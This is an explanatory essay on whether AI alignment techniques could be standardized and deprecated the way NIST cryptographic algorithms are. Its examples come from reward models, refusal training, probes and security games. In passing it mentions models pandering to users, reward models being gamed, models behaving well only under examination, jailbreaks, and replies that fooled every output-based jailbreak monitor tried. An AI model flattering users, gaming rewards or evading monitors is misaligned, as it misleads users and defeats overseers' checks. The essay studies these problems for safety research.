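# Could alignment techniques be standardized and deprecated the way cryptographic primitives are?

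## Cryptographic standards, alignment techniques and the proposal to treat them alike

Cryptographic primitives are the basic mathematical algorithms used to protect information. They include ciphers, which scramble a message so that only someone with the right secret key can read it; hash functions, which reduce a file of any size to a short fingerprint; and digital signature schemes, which let a reader check who issued a document. Engineers seldom design primitives themselves. They build larger security systems from primitives in published standards, many of which come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. Federal agencies must follow NIST's standards outside national security work, and companies and other governments adopt them by choice. When researchers find serious enough weaknesses in a standard algorithm, NIST withdraws it.

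An alignment technique is a method for making an AI model behave as its developers intend, or for detecting when it does not. Developers have no settled list of approved techniques. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey with contributions from more than 100 experts, found that companies apply different safeguards, disclose very different amounts about them, and have yet to establish best practices. One possible remedy is to copy cryptography by choosing alignment techniques in open contests, letting anyone attack them, publishing the best as standards and withdrawing them when they fail.

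### The layers of a secure connection

When a padlock appears beside a bank's web address, the browser and the bank's computer have set up an encrypted connection. The safety of that connection depends on four layers.

The lowest layer is the primitive, here the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a cipher that NIST chose through an open competition. AES only takes a 16-byte block and a key and produces 16 scrambled bytes. The protocol, Transport Layer Security (TLS), specifies how the browser checks that it has reached the real bank, how the two sides agree on a key that an eavesdropper cannot learn, and which algorithms they then use. Version 1.2 of TLS requires support for AES (NIST, 2016). The implementation is the code that carries out AES and TLS on a particular phone or server. Several companies may write their own code for the same standard, and any of them may introduce a mistake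 that is not in the standard. The key is a random number that the two computers create for this connection and afterwards discard.

Any layer can fail while the other three are sound, and the padlock may look the same when one does. NIST's publications partly follow this division. Its most formal standards specify primitives such as ciphers and hash functions, while separate guidelines cover how to apply a cipher to long messages, agree on keys and generate random numbers.

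In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a writer on military communication, set out the rule that a cryptographic system must not depend on secrecy and that its capture by the enemy must cause no trouble. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, put it more briefly: "The enemy knows the system being used." *CIPHR* (2026), a paper on protecting chip designs, states the rule in modern terms, requiring a system to remain secure when everything about it except the key is public.

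Kerckhoffs's principle allows that hiding a design has some value. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025) grants that an attacker facing a hidden system must first work out how it operates. But relying on that delay is dangerous, because attackers can still find a hidden flaw, while outsiders who might have reported it cannot examine the design. A leaked design is also harder to replace than a leaked key, since a bank can change a key in moments, but changing a design may mean rebuilding every device that contains it. Public standards depend on this principle. NIST can publish every detail of AES because the cipher's security does not depend on keeping its design secret.

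### How a cryptographic standard begins and ends

A competition starts when NIST announces a need and invites comment on how to judge the candidates. It then issues a call with submission requirements and a schedule, and researchers anywhere may enter a design. NIST asks for a precise statement of each design's security, with mathematical proofs where they exist. Other researchers, including rival entrants, then try to break the candidates and publish their results, which is called cryptanalysis. After each round NIST drops some designs and explains why, until about five strong ones remain for the last round. The winning designers give up their intellectual property claims, and NIST publishes a draft standard for at least 90 days of comment before the Secretary of Commerce approves the final text. Laboratories test commercial products against the standard. NIST reviews each formal standard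 at least every five years and may renew, revise or withdraw it. An algorithm that is being phased out may be deprecated for some years, meaning that its use is still permitted but carries a known risk and is due to end. NIST can also withdraw an algorithm immediately. The whole process takes years and a lot of work, so NIST favours competitions when experts have not yet agreed on the best approach and the candidates need much new cryptanalysis.

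### How three alignment techniques work

Developers also build AI models in stages. They collect and clean data, then pre-train a model on billions or trillions of examples, which gives it broad knowledge but does little to teach it how to behave as an assistant. Post-training shapes that behaviour with techniques such as reward models and refusal training. Developers then combine the model with other software, including any monitors, to make a product. After releasing it, they keep watching and updating it.

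A **reward model** gives another model's answers a score. Developers need one because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, though people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, describes the standard procedure. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. From many such choices, developers train a second language model, fitted with a small final layer that outputs a single number, $r$. The usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for prompt $x$:

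$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(y_1 \mid x) - r(y_2 \mid x)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\log P$ over the recorded pairs. The predictions depend only on the difference between two scores, so a single score means nothing on its own, and adding ten points to every score would change no prediction.

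The reward model then stands in for the human judges. The main model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the main model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert calls the score a proxy objective, meaning that it approximates what people want but can diverge from it. Bengio and colleagues give flattery as an example, since models trained on human approval sometimes pander to the user. Customers ordinarily don't interact with the reward model, which affects the product only through training.

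**Refusal training** teaches a model to decline harmful requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI does it. In the first stage, developers attach the company's written policy to a prompt that raises a safety question and have a reasoning model answer. A judge model filters out unsafe answers. The developers then train the new model on the remaining answers, with the policy text removed from the prompt, so that it learns to apply the policy without seeing it. After this stage, they use reinforcement learning, itself an alignment technique, with reward models supplying the scores.

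OpenAI trained its o3 model to make a two-way decision, comply or refuse, largely according to the intent that a request seemed to show. For GPT-5 it moved to a successor called safe-completion, which judges the answer instead. One reward model scores safety, $s$, from 0 to 1, and another scores helpfulness, $h$, on the same scale. The final reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

A very helpful but seriously unsafe answer, with $h = 0.9$ and $s = 0$, scores 0. A refusal that points the user to a safe alternative might have $h = 0.5$ and $s = 1$, and scores 0.5. Yuan and colleagues compared the two methods on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. In a controlled comparison, safe-completion gave safer results on requests that could be used for good or harm, and similar results on openly malicious ones.

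In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train three open models to refuse: worked examples, examples that include reasoning about the safety decision, and comparisons between better and worse answers. The method, and not just the data, changed how the models computed a refusal internally. "Refusal training" therefore refers to a family of methods, much as "cipher" does.

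A **monitor** is a separate system that reads a model's inputs, outputs or reasoning and flags or blocks some of what it reads. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The company built them because refusal training alone is not robust enough. One option is to have a second language model classify each request, which works well but can double the running cost if the second model is as capable as the first. A cheaper option is a probe, a small classifier that takes the main model's activations as input. Activations are the internal numbers that the model computes anyway while reading the request.

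Developers train a probe to score requests, using examples labeled harmful or harmless. If the score for a new request passes a chosen threshold, the system intervenes. A low threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate customers. This trade-off is hard in cybersecurity because people defending networks ask many of the same questions as attackers. Kramár and colleagues got their lowest error by combining a probe with a language model. The probe handled the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to the language model, so the combination cost far less than having the language model read everything. The error bars were wide, so its lead in accuracy is uncertain. Google has since added probes to its Gemini products to guard against cyber misuse.

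An operator can replace a monitor without retraining the main model. But a probe is less portable than a monitor that reads text, because its input is one particular model's activations. Many products now combine these safeguards by putting filters and monitors around a safety-trained model.

### What AI safety has borrowed from security

The idea that alignment researchers should study security is not new. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI developers are repeating an old mistake from software security by patching each attack as it appears and leaving the underlying weakness in place. Attacks on language models are easy to construct, while defences take effort and rarely protect against the next kind of attack. One very simple attack worked against OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, from September 2022 to July 2024.

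The paper, by David Williams-King, Linh Le, Adam Oberman and Yoshua Bengio, draws six lessons:

- A language model receives its developer's instructions and its user's text in one stream. Older programming languages have a similar fault, since they do not reliably keep data apart from commands.
- A defender cannot stay ahead when a new attack costs far less than a new defence.
- Safety training comes late in a model's construction, and security added to a finished system tends to leave gaps, as it did in the routing of internet traffic.
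- A model may earn a high reward without doing what its trainers wanted, much as a network operator can announce false routes for its own gain.
- Malicious software often behaves well under examination, and a model could do the same.
- Where failure would be catastrophic, engineers need formal methods, which means mathematical guarantees that a system meets its specification.

Williams-King and colleagues predicted that attackers would keep winning until developers adopted more principled defences, designed in from the start. A year later, Bengio and colleagues reported that the success rate of attacks on safeguards had been falling but was still relatively high. The six lessons come mostly from software and network engineering, and cryptography appears mainly as a way to repair internet routing.

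Other writers draw different lessons from security and cryptography. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) recommends layered defences, continual updates and monitoring for unusual behaviour. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* applies to AI the long debate in security over openness, and stresses the value of outside scrutiny. The manager of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit, argues in the series *How security and cryptography can aid AI safety* that AI safety still neglects both fields. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) cautions that it is unclear what assumption could support provable defences for AI agents, meaning models that use tools and take actions. In cryptography, such defences rest on a stated assumption, such as the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its prime factors.

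### The argument in six premises

Giving alignment techniques the life cycle of a cryptographic standard would be a larger step than borrowing a lesson from security, because it would require a public process with the authority to decide which techniques developers should use and when they must stop. The case for it rests on six premises.

1. **An alignment technique is a stable object that someone can specify.** Two correct implementations of AES, given the same key and the same block, produce the same output. A standard for refusal training would likewise have to describe something definite enough for separate companies to build and for a third party to check.
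2. **There is an agreed test of when a technique has failed.** Cryptographers need to know what counts as breaking a cipher before they can say that someone has done it. Developers would need a comparable line between a monitor that sometimes errs and a monitor that no longer deserves reliance.
3. **Competition and public attack separate strong methods from weak ones.** Survival under years of expert attack has to be evidence of strength, and publishing the attacks has to help defenders more than it helps criminals.
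4. **Strong methods stay strong when developers combine them and put them into code.** Customers use whole products, so a good result for one part has to tell them something about the whole.
5. **Developers withdraw failed methods in time.** A notice of withdrawal protects nobody while the old method is still running.
6. **A trusted body can run the process.** It needs expert staff, independence from the companies whose methods it judges, and enough standing for others to follow its decisions.

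If all six premises hold, alignment techniques could have standards and retirement dates much as ciphers do. The premises are not equally important, though. Without a definite object and a test of failure, a competition could not compare entries or pick a winner. Slow withdrawal would weaken the case less, since developers could still learn from open competitions while old methods remained in products. The comparison also depends on how well cryptography itself meets these conditions. If cryptographers also have trouble combining sound parts or retiring old ones, the same trouble in AI is a poor reason to reject the proposal, but it does limit how much safety a standard could guarantee.

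## What would be standardized: an algorithm, a training recipe or a trained model

A company that writes its own version of AES can check it against test vectors, which are published examples that each give a key, an input block and the correct output. If the code's output for the same key and block differs by even one bit, the code is wrong. Passing a few examples does not prove that the code is right for every input, but anyone can repeat the check on any machine and get the same result. This works because AES is a fixed function, so the same key and block always give the same output.

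Training an AI model involves chance. At the start of pre-training, a computer fills the model with random numbers and shuffles the training examples. A number called the random seed controls both steps, so two developers who follow the same instructions with different seeds end up with different models.

### Why a training recipe has no test vectors

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the seed matters for refusals. The researchers started from small, one-billion-parameter models that others had pre-trained on 25 different datasets, with three models per dataset that differed only in their seed. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples, for a total of 150 models. They tested each model 20 times on each of about 3,200 jailbreaks (prompts written to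 get around safety training) and recorded how often it failed to refuse each one.

Pairs of models from the same pre-training run had an average correlation of 0.984 in their patterns of failures across the prompts, where 1 would mean the same pattern. The average fell to 0.811 when the pre-training seed differed, and to 0.779 when the pre-training data differed as well. Two repeats of one pre-training run from its original seed produced models that resembled the original, and each other, barely more than models with different seeds did. Graphics chips do not always carry out the same calculation identically, and the small differences add up over a long training run.

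So a standards body could publish a range for the average, but not a prompt together with the reply that a correctly trained model must give. Cryptography has a precedent in NIST's guidance on physical noise sources for random numbers, which relies on statistical tests because a good source has no correct output to compare against.

The range would have to be wider for some measures than for others. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds for each of three refusal-training recipes on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. The rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests differed by at most 2.3 percentage points between seeds, but one measure of wrongly refused harmless requests differed by up to 8. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained models further on ordinary questions and answers, which tends to weaken refusals,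 and repeated each run with five seeds. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model from Meta fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another. If a standard set its limit at 78%, the same procedure could pass or fail depending on the seed.

A range would also partly measure the base model rather than the safety training. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, where all models had the same safety training, the pre-training data accounted for about half of the variation in how often models failed overall, and the individual pre-training run for about a third, though both estimates are rough. A developer could therefore follow a refusal-training standard exactly and still miss the range because of the base model.

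A trained model's behavior is much more repeatable than the results of a training recipe, but less exact than a cipher's output. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran the same prompts repeatedly with random sampling switched off. Between 5% and 12% of prompts, depending on the model, still got a refusal in one run and compliance in another. Some of those flips came from the judge model that labelled the replies.

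### Algorithms, datasets and full recipes

A standard could instead specify one ingredient of training, the simplest being the **training algorithm**. A developer's code would have to carry out the specified calculation, which inspectors could check with test vectors. Under the Bradley-Terry formula for reward models, for example, the penalty $-\log P$ is 0.693 when two answers have equal scores and 0.127 when the preferred answer leads by two points. Every correct program must return those numbers, whatever model the developer is training. But an inspector who confirms them learns almost nothing about how the finished model will behave, because that depends mostly on the data and the base model.

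A **dataset** is just as easy to identify. An auditor can compute the file's hash and confirm that the developer holds the exact version in the standard, though only training records can show that the developer used it. But the dataset's effect depends on the base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same human preferences, one starting from Llama and the other from Google's Gemma. When the researchers asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama-based model to variations of "Freedom".

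Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, and the same leanings appeared. With roughly 100,000 or more recorded preferences, the gap between reward models built on Llama and Gemma largely disappeared on the two kinds of value the team measured. Those built on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000. A standard dataset would therefore need a list of the base models it was tested on.

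A **full recipe** specifies the data, the algorithm, the settings and the order of the steps. An auditor could check the developer's code and logs against it. If the developer changed the base model, they would have to rerun the whole recipe and test the new model, because results from the old one are weak evidence about it. This makes a recipe hard to certify, but for reward models it may be the most useful thing to share.

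### Reward models and the models they train

If a trained reward model could be reused across different models, a standards body could test it once and let every developer train with it. This would work only if the reward model's test score predicted how well other models turn out after training with it.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a widely used test of this kind. It has 1,865 prompts covering factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and other areas. For most prompts, the reward model scores four answers, only one of them correct, and passes if the correct one scores highest. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The team then checked whether scores on the test predicted success in two practical uses.

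In best-of-N sampling, which involves no training, a language model writes several answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers, so the benchmark predicts reward model performance well in this use.

Reinforcement learning gave a different result. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same language model, Tulu 3 8B. The benchmark identified the weakest reward models, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good results. Some of the highest scorers did much worse because they started from a different model than the one in training. Even reward models that started from Llama 3.1 Instruct worked poorly for Tulu 3, although both descend from the same base model. The researchers advise using the recipe of a high-scoring reward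 model to build a new one that suits the model in training, instead of downloading the finished weights.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer a mathematical explanation. Benchmarks of this kind check whether a reward model puts answers in the right order. Reinforcement learning also needs clear gaps between the scores. Suppose one reward model gives a good answer 0.51 and a bad one 0.50, while another gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Both rank the answers correctly, but the first gives the training algorithm very little to work with. Razin and colleagues measure the spread as the variance of the scores:

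$$V = \mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model in training, $y$ is its answer to prompt $x$, and $r$ is the reward model's score. They prove that the time needed to improve the language model by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, with $V$ averaged over the training prompts. If this average variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time grows tenfold. Training can therefore be very slow even with a reward model that ranks every answer correctly, if its scores vary little.

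The formula contains $\pi$, so the variance depends on both the reward model and the language model. The same reward model may give widely spread scores to one language model's answers and nearly equal scores to another's. Razin and colleagues tested four public reward models on several language models and found that the best reward model depended on the language model. Best-of-N sampling avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores, which is consistent with the high correlation that Malik and colleagues found.

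Other results also suggest that a reward model's test score is an imperfect guide to how well it will train another model. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a reward model with 8 billion parameters was very accurate on a fixed test but gave almost the same score to every answer in a group. One with 1.7 billion parameters spread its scores more and produced the better model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models of the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after training. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), benchmark scores were a fair guide overall, but how easily a reward model could be gamed mattered more.

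Better tests may close part of the gap. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, studied reward models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. Two of them had almost equal scores on RewardBench 2, 87.9 and 88.5. The team used each to train the same Qwen model. One version kept improving, while the other's performance collapsed even as its reward kept rising. The reward model behind the collapse had bad reasons for 36.7% of its correct choices, against 20.1% for the other, so a test that also graded the reasons would have distinguished the two.

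Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, adjusted the accuracy score to ignore mistakes that were unlikely to affect training, then tested it with 13 reward models and four language models. The adjusted score usually predicted the outcome better than plain accuracy, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Computing it also requires sample answers from the language model being trained. The score therefore applies to a specific pairing of reward model and language model, and a certificate based on it would have to name both models and the training algorithm.

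### Open safety classifiers as portable parts

A **safety classifier** is a monitor that reads text and labels it, for example as harmful or as a refusal. Some developers publish the weights, the numbers a model has learned, so that anyone can run an identical copy. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard are two examples. Chang and colleagues used WildGuard to label the replies of all 150 models they studied, with Qwen3Guard as a second opinion. They did not have to retrain either classifier because both read text rather than activations.

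Among trained models, one that scores text is the closest thing to a cipher. To conform, a company would run the published file, using a hash to confirm that it had the right one. The standard could include a list of texts with their expected scores and allow a small tolerance for rounding. It would also have to specify the numerical precision, because storing the model's weights in fewer bits can change some labels. Fraser and colleagues, for instance, ran their benchmark's judge model with each weight compressed to four bits.

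A classifier still differs from AES in two ways. First, people can disagree about the correct label, but not about the correct output of AES. When two members of Chang's team separately labelled 1,200 replies as refusals or not, their agreement was 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Second, when a company replaces its main model, the classifier stays the same but the text it judges changes. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which advanced models wrote replies that fooled every output-based jailbreak monitor the experimenters tried. A standard could name a classifier once, but someone would have to measure its accuracy again for each new main model.

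### Evaluation procedures

A standard could also leave the choice of technique to developers and name the test that their models must take. Such a test, or **evaluation procedure**, consists of the prompts, settings, judge and scoring rule, and conformity means using all of them as written. Its main attraction is that an auditor can repeat the run and the procedure stays the same from one model to the next.

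In practice, it is hard to keep evaluation conditions the same. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, list the ways results drift. Many evaluations use a proprietary model as the judge, which the company that owns it may change. Software libraries differ in how they split text into tokens or format a conversation. Two laboratories can therefore get results that are difficult to compare, even with the same model, prompts and attack.

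Schwinn and colleagues propose narrower tests. One would check only whether an attack can make a model use slurs, because a program can detect a slur far more reliably than it can judge harm in general. In another, developers would train a model to withhold a secret unless it receives a particular hidden input. Everyone would know in advance that a successful input exists and could tell without a judge whether an attacker had found one. They also want shared leaderboards with common rules, and they want companies to give researchers access to fixed versions of their models for guaranteed periods.

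The team also describes drawbacks of narrow tests. Real attackers face whole products with filters and monitoring, and progress on a simplified task may create a false sense of security. Image-recognition defences that did well in controlled tests failed against changes as simple as a shift in colour. Models may also improve so quickly that the simple tests become irrelevant. The team therefore recommends using narrow tests alongside realistic ones. A standard could use the narrow tests to compare techniques, but passing them would be only weak evidence that a complete product is safe.

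### Developers' processes

The last candidate is a **developer's process**, meaning what a company must do, record and disclose, whichever techniques it uses. An auditor would check the records. When the model changes, the rule stays the same and the company repeats the steps.

Vishwarupe and colleagues have drafted one such process for scientific papers. They want NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, to require it whenever a paper says an advanced model is safe enough or has adequate safeguards. Researchers would list each safety claim and the material needed to check it. If they report that a model refuses 94% of harmful prompts, for example, they would have to supply the prompts, the judge's instructions, the scoring rules and the exact model version. A scope statement would describe the test environment, any filters or monitors in use, and the main uncertainties.

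The proposal has three levels of disclosure. Researchers would normally publish the material. If publication could help someone cause harm, a confidential panel would examine it instead. If even that were too risky, the claim could appear only as background, and the paper could not use it to argue that a model is ready for release. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that these rules need not drive companies away from the conference, because a company can always make a narrower claim. They add that even if laboratory results never match real use, a scope statement at least makes the mismatch traceable. They suggest starting with a checklist and then trying the confidential panel on at most five papers a year.

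A process standard is stable because it sets few requirements for the model itself. A company could follow every step and still release an unsafe model, as long as it reported the results honestly.

### What a standard could name

A standard could identify four of the candidates exactly: an algorithm's formula, a dataset, the weights of a safety classifier, and an evaluation procedure with every component fixed. A process is definite enough to audit. A standard for a reward model used in training would also have to name the language model and the training algorithm.

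A standard could include a full training recipe, such as one for refusal training, only as recommended practice. The binding requirement would be a test that each finished model must pass. Certification would then apply to one version of one model and lapse whenever the developer retrained it. An AI developer would therefore need a new certificate for every release, whereas a company that approves AES for its products can rely on that decision for decades.

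## What it means for a method to be broken

A test that every model must pass needs an agreed definition of failure. Cryptographers set theirs before anyone attacks an algorithm. They describe a game between an attacker and the owner of a secret key, with fixed rules and a stated limit on the attacker's resources. The algorithm is broken when someone can win the game more often, or with fewer resources, than its designers promised.

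### Security as a game

David Evans, in the lecture slides *FOSAD Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2019), lists what the rules must cover: the attacker's goal, information, possible actions and resources. A common game for encryption has four steps:

1. The owner picks a random key and keeps it hidden.
2. The attacker sends messages of their choice and sees each one in encrypted form.
3. The attacker submits two more messages of equal length. The owner tosses a coin to choose one, encrypts it and returns the result.
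4. The attacker says which message it was.

A blind guess is right half the time, so cryptographers measure how far an attacker $A$ departs from guessing, which they call the advantage:

$$\mathrm{Adv}(A) = \left|\Pr[A \text{ wins}] - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

The scheme is secure if the advantage is negligible for every attacker within the budget. In theoretical work, "negligible" means the advantage shrinks faster than any fixed power of $1/k$ as the key length $k$ grows. For a cipher with a fixed key length, cryptographers use actual numbers. For example, someone who tries $t$ different keys against a 128-bit cipher finds the right one with probability $t/2^{128}$. The owner can tell who won without any judgement, by comparing the attacker's answer with the coin.

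### Proofs by reduction

A game only defines security. For many schemes, the main evidence that they meet that definition is a reduction, a proof that anyone who could win the game could also solve a problem that experts believe to be hard.

A stream cipher stretches a short key into a long stream of random-looking bits, then flips each bit of the message wherever the stream has a 1. If the stream were truly random, the result would contain no information about the message, and an attacker would win exactly half the time. If an attacker could win 60% of the time against the real cipher, anyone could use that attacker as a detector by playing the game many times with streams from an unknown source. A win rate near 60% would mean that the streams came from the cipher, and a rate near 50% that they were truly random. So if nobody can tell the cipher's streams from random bits, nobody can win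 60% of the time.

A reduction can fail if its proof contains a mistake. Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) reports that AI models found an error in the published security proof of an encryption scheme called KINDI. The hard problem can also turn out to be easier than people thought. HAWK, a candidate in a NIST competition for digital signatures, relies on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found an unexploited symmetry in HAWK's lattice that two years of expert review had missed. The symmetry cut the expected number of steps needed to break the smallest version from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results*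 (2026), points out that public-key cryptography depends on only a few such problems, and that too few people have studied them for anyone to be sure that no good attacks remain.

### Security margin and the seven-round attack on AES

Confidence in AES comes from decades of failed attacks, because its security has no reduction to a simpler hard problem. Cryptographers can measure how close those attacks have come. AES-128, the version with a 128-bit key, scrambles each block in ten nearly identical rounds. Cryptanalysts attack versions with fewer rounds, and the gap between the strongest known attack and one that would defeat the full cipher is the security margin.

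In July 2026 Anthropic published a better attack on seven rounds, which Mythos Preview had found almost entirely on its own. Nasr and Carlini's *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* explains how it works. An attack from 2013 combined a huge precomputed table with guesses at nine bytes of key material. For one of those bytes, it had to try all 256 possible values before each comparison with the table. The model found a kind of fingerprint that stays the same whatever that byte is, so the attacker no longer has to guess it. Computing the fingerprint takes extra work, but further shortcuts limit how much. The whole attack now takes between $2^{89.3}$ and $2^{91.4}$ cipher operations, depending on how one counts, down from $2^{99}$, which makes it about 200 to 800 times faster.

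The attack is still far from practical. It requires the key's owner to encrypt $2^{105}$ blocks that the attacker has chosen. According to *An improved attack on 7-round AES*, an explanation for engineers, just sending them at a terabyte per second would take about 20 trillion years. The new attack also covers no more rounds than the old one, so the margin is still three rounds.

Nasr and Carlini add that the best attacks on all ten rounds are only about four times faster than trying every key, a gain of about two bits. The strict academic standard counts any attack faster than trying every key as a break, so by that standard full AES is already broken. Nobody proposes to withdraw it for that reason. Cryptographers can therefore measure an attack exactly, but they must decide separately whether it is bad enough to retire a cipher.

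### What counts as success in three fields

Nicholas Carlini, one of the two researchers behind the AES paper, is better known for defeating defences in machine learning. In his lecture *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning*, he compared the chance of a successful attack that each of three fields accepts with the chance that it calls a break. He credits the comparison to Evans, who put an early form of it in a 2018 keynote, *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?*

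| Field | Accepted chance of success | Counts as broken |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | $2^{-128}$ | $2^{-127}$ |
| Computer systems | $2^{-32}$, about 1 in 4 billion | $2^{-20}$, about 1 in a million |
| Machine learning | $2^{-1}$, a coin toss | $2^{0}$, always |

A cryptographer would thus object if an attack's chance of success doubled, even if it remained negligible. In machine learning, a defence that stopped half of all attacks could count as a success. These numbers exaggerate the contrast, since full AES itself falls slightly short of the first row. They also come from research on image classifiers. The best safeguards on current language models stop well over half of attacks, but the gap between the fields is still enormous.

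Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently. In a million attempts, it would give about 10,000 harmful answers. One persistent person would need far fewer tries. The chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - 0.99^{\,n}$$

which passes 50% at 69 attempts and 99% at 459. Raising the refusal rate to 99.9999% would still allow one harmful answer per million attempts on average. A million guesses at a 128-bit key, by contrast, would succeed with a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-33}$.

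Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failures and reuse whatever works. An average refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to what a skilled attacker could achieve. The consequences of a successful attack also differ. One correct key exposes everything the key protects, while a single harmful answer may do little damage or a great deal, so a standard would probably need a much stricter limit for help with weapons than for insults.

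### Why alignment has no such game

To turn a refusal rate into a security game, someone has to decide which answers count as wins for the attacker. Carlini explained why this is difficult in a talk to alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. An image classifier has the simple aim of labeling a picture correctly. But a developer who wants a model never to explain how to build a bomb needs a function that equals 1 for every answer containing such instructions and 0 for every other answer, and Carlini did not know how to write one.

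Researchers had made little progress even with the simpler aim after about ten years and 9,000 papers. Carlini said text might be easier to defend than images because an attacker has fewer possible changes to try. But he could tell within two days whether a defence for an image classifier worked, and he doubted that anyone could do the same for a language model.

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem through each part of the game. Work on images usually limits the attacker to tiny changes, such as shifting each pixel's brightness by at most 8 steps on a 255-step scale. Work on language models sets no comparable limit, because any input might produce a forbidden answer.

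| | Encryption | Image classifier | Language model safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | Identify the encrypted message | Cause a wrong label | Obtain a harmful answer |
| Limit on the attacker | Computing time and number of requests | Size of the change to each pixel | None that researchers agree on |
| How to tell who won | Compare with the coin toss | Compare with the true label | Ask a person or another model |

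The last row is especially problematic. A judge model makes mistakes, and an attack may fool both the judge and the safeguard. The definition can also become circular. In an extreme case described by Rando and colleagues, a developer could put the same judge inside the product and block every answer it flags as harmful. The product would then get a perfect score by definition, however many harmful answers the judge missed. Human judges only partly solve these problems, because people without expert knowledge often cannot tell whether dangerous-looking instructions would work. It is also unclear whether some cases count as attacks, such as a model repeating harmful text that the user supplied.

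Rando and colleagues argue that it is hard to check that a model never reveals dangerous knowledge, because the same knowledge can appear in many forms. They are responding to the view that refusals are in one respect simpler than image recognition, since a model only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the context, while a classifier must label every picture correctly.

People also disagree about what the model should do. Shafi Goldwasser, who developed one of the central definitions of secure encryption with Silvio Micali in the 1980s, looked for a definition of alignment. She told Quanta Magazine that "human values seem to be a moving target" (*Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes*, 2025). A company can avoid part of this dispute by writing its own policy and counting violations of it. That fixes the rules, but someone must still interpret them, and another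 company may write different ones.

### Two proofs about the limits of guardrails

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev starts from such a policy and argues that no finite set of guardrails can enforce it against every possible prompt. His proof adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which showed that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement. Vassilev assumes at first that prompts can have any length and that computing power is unlimited. In his proof, a "checker" is any procedure that can verify whether a proposed proof is correct.

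1. The policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt with harmless words.
2. Consider the statement "every program that prints this prompt is longer than $n$ bits". Only finitely many programs have $n$ bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Suppose the checker could verify a proof of that statement for one of them. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found such a case, and print the prompt. Only the number $n$ inside this program changes with $n$, and writing it down takes about $\log_2 n$ bits. For a large enough $n$, the whole program is shorter than $n$ bits.
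4. A short program would then have printed a prompt that only longer programs can print. That is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify such a proof.

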